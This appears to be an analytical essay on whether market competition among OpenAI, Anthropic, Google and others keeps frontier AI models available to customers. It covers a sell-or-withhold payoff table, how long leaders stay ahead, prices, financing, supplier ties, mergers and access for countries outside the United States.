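Suppose two companies finish equally good models at the same time. If both sell, competition keeps prices down and each earns, say, $4 billion. If only one sells, it earns $10 billion. A company that withholds its model earns nothing from customers but gains w, the extra value of keeping the model private. A company can sell a model and also use it for its own research, so w counts only the gains from denying rivals the model and from using the chips that would have served customers. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, in billions of dollars.

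| | B sells | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | 4, 4 | 10, w |
| A withholds | w, 10 | w, w |

Whatever its rival does, each company does better by selling if w is 2 and by withholding if w is 12. If w is 6, a company does better by withholding when its rival sells (6 against 4) and by selling when its rival withholds (10 against 6). One company will then probably sell while the other withholds, so customers can still buy the model, though at a higher price than if both sold.

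Competition is a stronger safeguard for access than it first appears, because each company that stops selling makes selling more attractive to those that remain. Access therefore closes only when every company would gain more from keeping its AI private than from being the only seller.

However, competition protects access only to capabilities that at least two companies have. If one company's model is much better than all others, customers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere until a rival catches up, so it matters how soon that happens.

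### How long a company stays in front

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but in many cases OpenAI was replacing its own model.

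The lead passed from one company to another only four times between January 2025 and June 2026. Google took it from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and with Gemini 3 Pro that November, and each time OpenAI took it back about three weeks later. Anthropic twice came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's best score, first with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with Fable 5. Both gaps are far smaller than the index's margin of error.

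The next table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores to show how many days each rival took to release a model that scored at least as high as the leader's.

| Leading model | Released | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 103 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | – | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | – | 70 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | – | none by mid-June | 84 |

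At least one rival matched each model within three and a half months. Anthropic took 182 days to match GPT-5, or 109 if Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.4 points lower, counts as a match. OpenAI was ahead for most of this period, but customers never went long without a close alternative. The table leaves out unreleased models.

### Prices

Competition should also push prices down. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell by 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by late summer, after several price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 per cent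 of its third-quarter revenue.

Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. The price of a given capability falls faster, because the models in each class also improve. For example, Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4.8 as for Opus 4.7.

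Better chips and algorithms would have cut costs even without competition, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on. The newest models are a partial exception. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that the price of Google's AI triples each year, and finds that the price of OpenAI's flagship has risen again after falling. Competition seems to make a capability cheap once several companies have it, but the first company to offer something better can still charge a lot.

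### Customers after June 2026

The June 2026 order took Anthropic's best public model off the market for nineteen days, which gave customers a reason to leave. According to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026), open-weight models from the Canadian company Cohere and from Moonshot and Z.ai in China immediately became a second source for businesses. MarketScale reports that OpenAI strengthened its market position during the shutdown.

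Yet the overall share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 per cent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Nearly 40 per cent paid OpenAI. The first figure counts any business that pays Anthropic at all, so it would not show a company moving most of its work to OpenAI while keeping a few Claude subscriptions. The data also come from Ramp's customers, which are disproportionately technology companies.

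Spending moved more, with OpenAI's annualised revenue rising 35 per cent in the first part of the third quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed Fable 5's disappointing uptake on its price and data-retention rules. It also describes businesses as willing to switch back and forth whenever either company releases a new model. This suggests that customers were mostly following quality and price, rather than trying to punish Anthropic for the shutdown or for its limits on help with building AI.

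Withholding models is expensive when customers switch this easily, and the argument from competition depends on that. But a company can withhold only its strongest model and keep selling the rest. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale throughout the shutdown. Willison reproduces a breakdown from Ramp of July spending on Anthropic's models, in which Opus 4.8 took 28 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 took 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 came third. If the strongest model brings in less than a tenth of sales, a company loses little revenue by keeping it private, provided its other models are as good as what rivals sell.

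### The cost of staying in the race

Competition may also fade because so few companies can afford to compete. The figures below come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026); from Willison; and from Epoch AI publications, including *The finances of AI* and *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
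|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, same quarter | nearly $10 billion |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, August 2026 | over $40 billion |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 | about $50 billion |
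| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, first quarter of 2026 | $156.1 billion |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute about every nine days, as much as the full development cost of the model it pitched to investors in 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

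Epoch AI identifies five developers at the frontier of compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. You and Bye report that every other dedicated developer, including the Chinese ones and France's Mistral, earned less than $1 billion a year at last count. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost such a company more than 38 years of revenue.

Companies don't have to pay for data centres out of revenue, though. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion for its chips, and other lenders put about $15.2 billion into five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent on the data centres if the tenant stops paying. Most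 of the debt that Broadcom backs carries 5.75 per cent interest. The chip debt it doesn't back carries 8.5 per cent and is also last in line for repayment.

Money is therefore less of a barrier than the totals suggest, at least for a company backed by a large supplier. A newcomer without that backing would pay more for loans and probably for chips. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. It gave this as one of the two main reasons for the quarter's loss.

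### Rivals who supply one another

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and Google sells the competing Gemini models. According to InterCapital, Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and will receive more than $100 billion from it over ten years. OpenAI depends on Microsoft as a supplier, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since April 2026.

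These ties let cloud companies weaken a competitor by refusing to renew a contract or back a loan. So far they have preferred to keep the income from these deals. A cloud company also earns more when the developers it supplies have many customers, so it has a reason to want their models on the market.

Long contracts create similar pressure on the developers. Anthropic's commitments average about $45 billion a year over roughly two decades, and it can hardly pay that without selling something. It could stop selling for a while, however, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating costs at the third-quarter level. If it expected private use of its models to produce transformative AI within two years, it could just about afford to withhold them, although its costs have been rising fast and its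 lenders might not wait.

Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little power to object. Under its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters after the company went public, and a trust with no financial stake would generally choose most of the board.

### Whether private use is becoming worth more

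Everything in the payoff table depends on w, and Anthropic evidently expects w to rise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In November, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

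OpenAI's researchers are using far more of their company's AI too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would multiply their use by 4,096, but it shows how quickly a company's own use of AI can begin to reduce the chips available to customers.

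Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were also twelve times those of a year earlier, so the value of keeping models private would have to grow extremely fast to overtake the value of selling access. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Such a shortage would let companies charge customers more, but it would also make every chip more valuable for research. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

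### What could end the rivalry

A merger would remove a competitor. OpenAI promised something close to a merger in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A full merger with Anthropic looks unlikely today. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and antitrust authorities would surely examine such a deal. A developer that fell behind might more easily sell itself to a richer company, as xAI did to SpaceX.

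A merger would raise prices but would not necessarily close access. In the payoff table, a merged company would earn 10 from selling and w from withholding, so it would withhold only if w exceeded 10, the same threshold as before. It would also have one fewer rival to keep the model from, so w might be lower.

A state-run project would change the incentives more. A government can pay for AI out of taxes, so it doesn't need customers and could reserve the best model for its own agencies. But such a project would cost far more than the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of American GDP. A government that took over the leading companies might therefore let them keep selling, at least to customers it trusted.

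The leaders could also agree among themselves to withhold their models. If w is 6, two companies that both withhold get 6 each, while two that both sell get 4 each, so both would gain from such an agreement. Either could then gain more by breaking it and selling alone for 10. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, which American antitrust law would make difficult. An agreement to slow down has the same weakness, which may be why, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

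### When a leader would share

Competitors might also agree to share knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states, though the model could also apply to companies. In each period, a player can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Each player benefits from its knowledge, especially knowledge the other lacks. Any discovery could bring transformative AI, which rewards the first player to reach it and harms the other. At the end of each period, the leading player can share some of its knowledge.

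A leader and a follower can avoid a race if the follower stops its own research and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to finish first. The race resumes if either side cheats.

Sharing knowledge can persuade a follower not to race even when money would not. If the leader only paid the follower to stay out, the leader would pull further ahead every year until it had no reason to keep paying. A follower that expected this would refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays the same, so the follower can still threaten to race.

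Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap and on how much ordinary AI is worth along the way:

- If ordinary AI is worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal.
- If it is worth a moderate amount and the stakes of finishing first are high, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three ahead sees no need to share, so they agree only when the gap is two.
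- If it is worth a great deal, both sides race whatever the gap.

The AI industry of 2026 looks closest to the last case, with two companies each earning more than $100 billion a year from ordinary AI. But revenue is only a rough stand-in for the benefits in the model, and fear of accidents could make a deal more attractive. The model also has only two players, while a real leader that bought off one follower would still have to worry about the others.

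Even a successful deal would not give followers equal access. The leader shares only its older discoveries, keeps its advantage throughout and reaches transformative AI first. The model ends at that point, so it doesn't cover whether the leader would share transformative AI.

### Countries shut out by the United States

Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protects an American customer who loses one supplier, but it protects a foreign customer only while the American government allows at least one of the three to sell abroad. During the June order, a French company could still use GPT-5.5 or Gemini because the order named only Anthropic's two models. If a similar order had covered all three companies, the French company could have used neither. None of the three officially sells its models in China, so their competition has not given Chinese developers legal access.

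Competition between companies can help an ally get access, but only while Washington allows it. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Union access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security research, and Sneos (2026) notes that Anthropic had made no matching offer. Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* expected the June order to strengthen the case for open-weight models and for AI infrastructure within each region, particularly in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A country that fears being shut out would benefit more from one capable supplier not subject to American law than from a fourth competitor in California.
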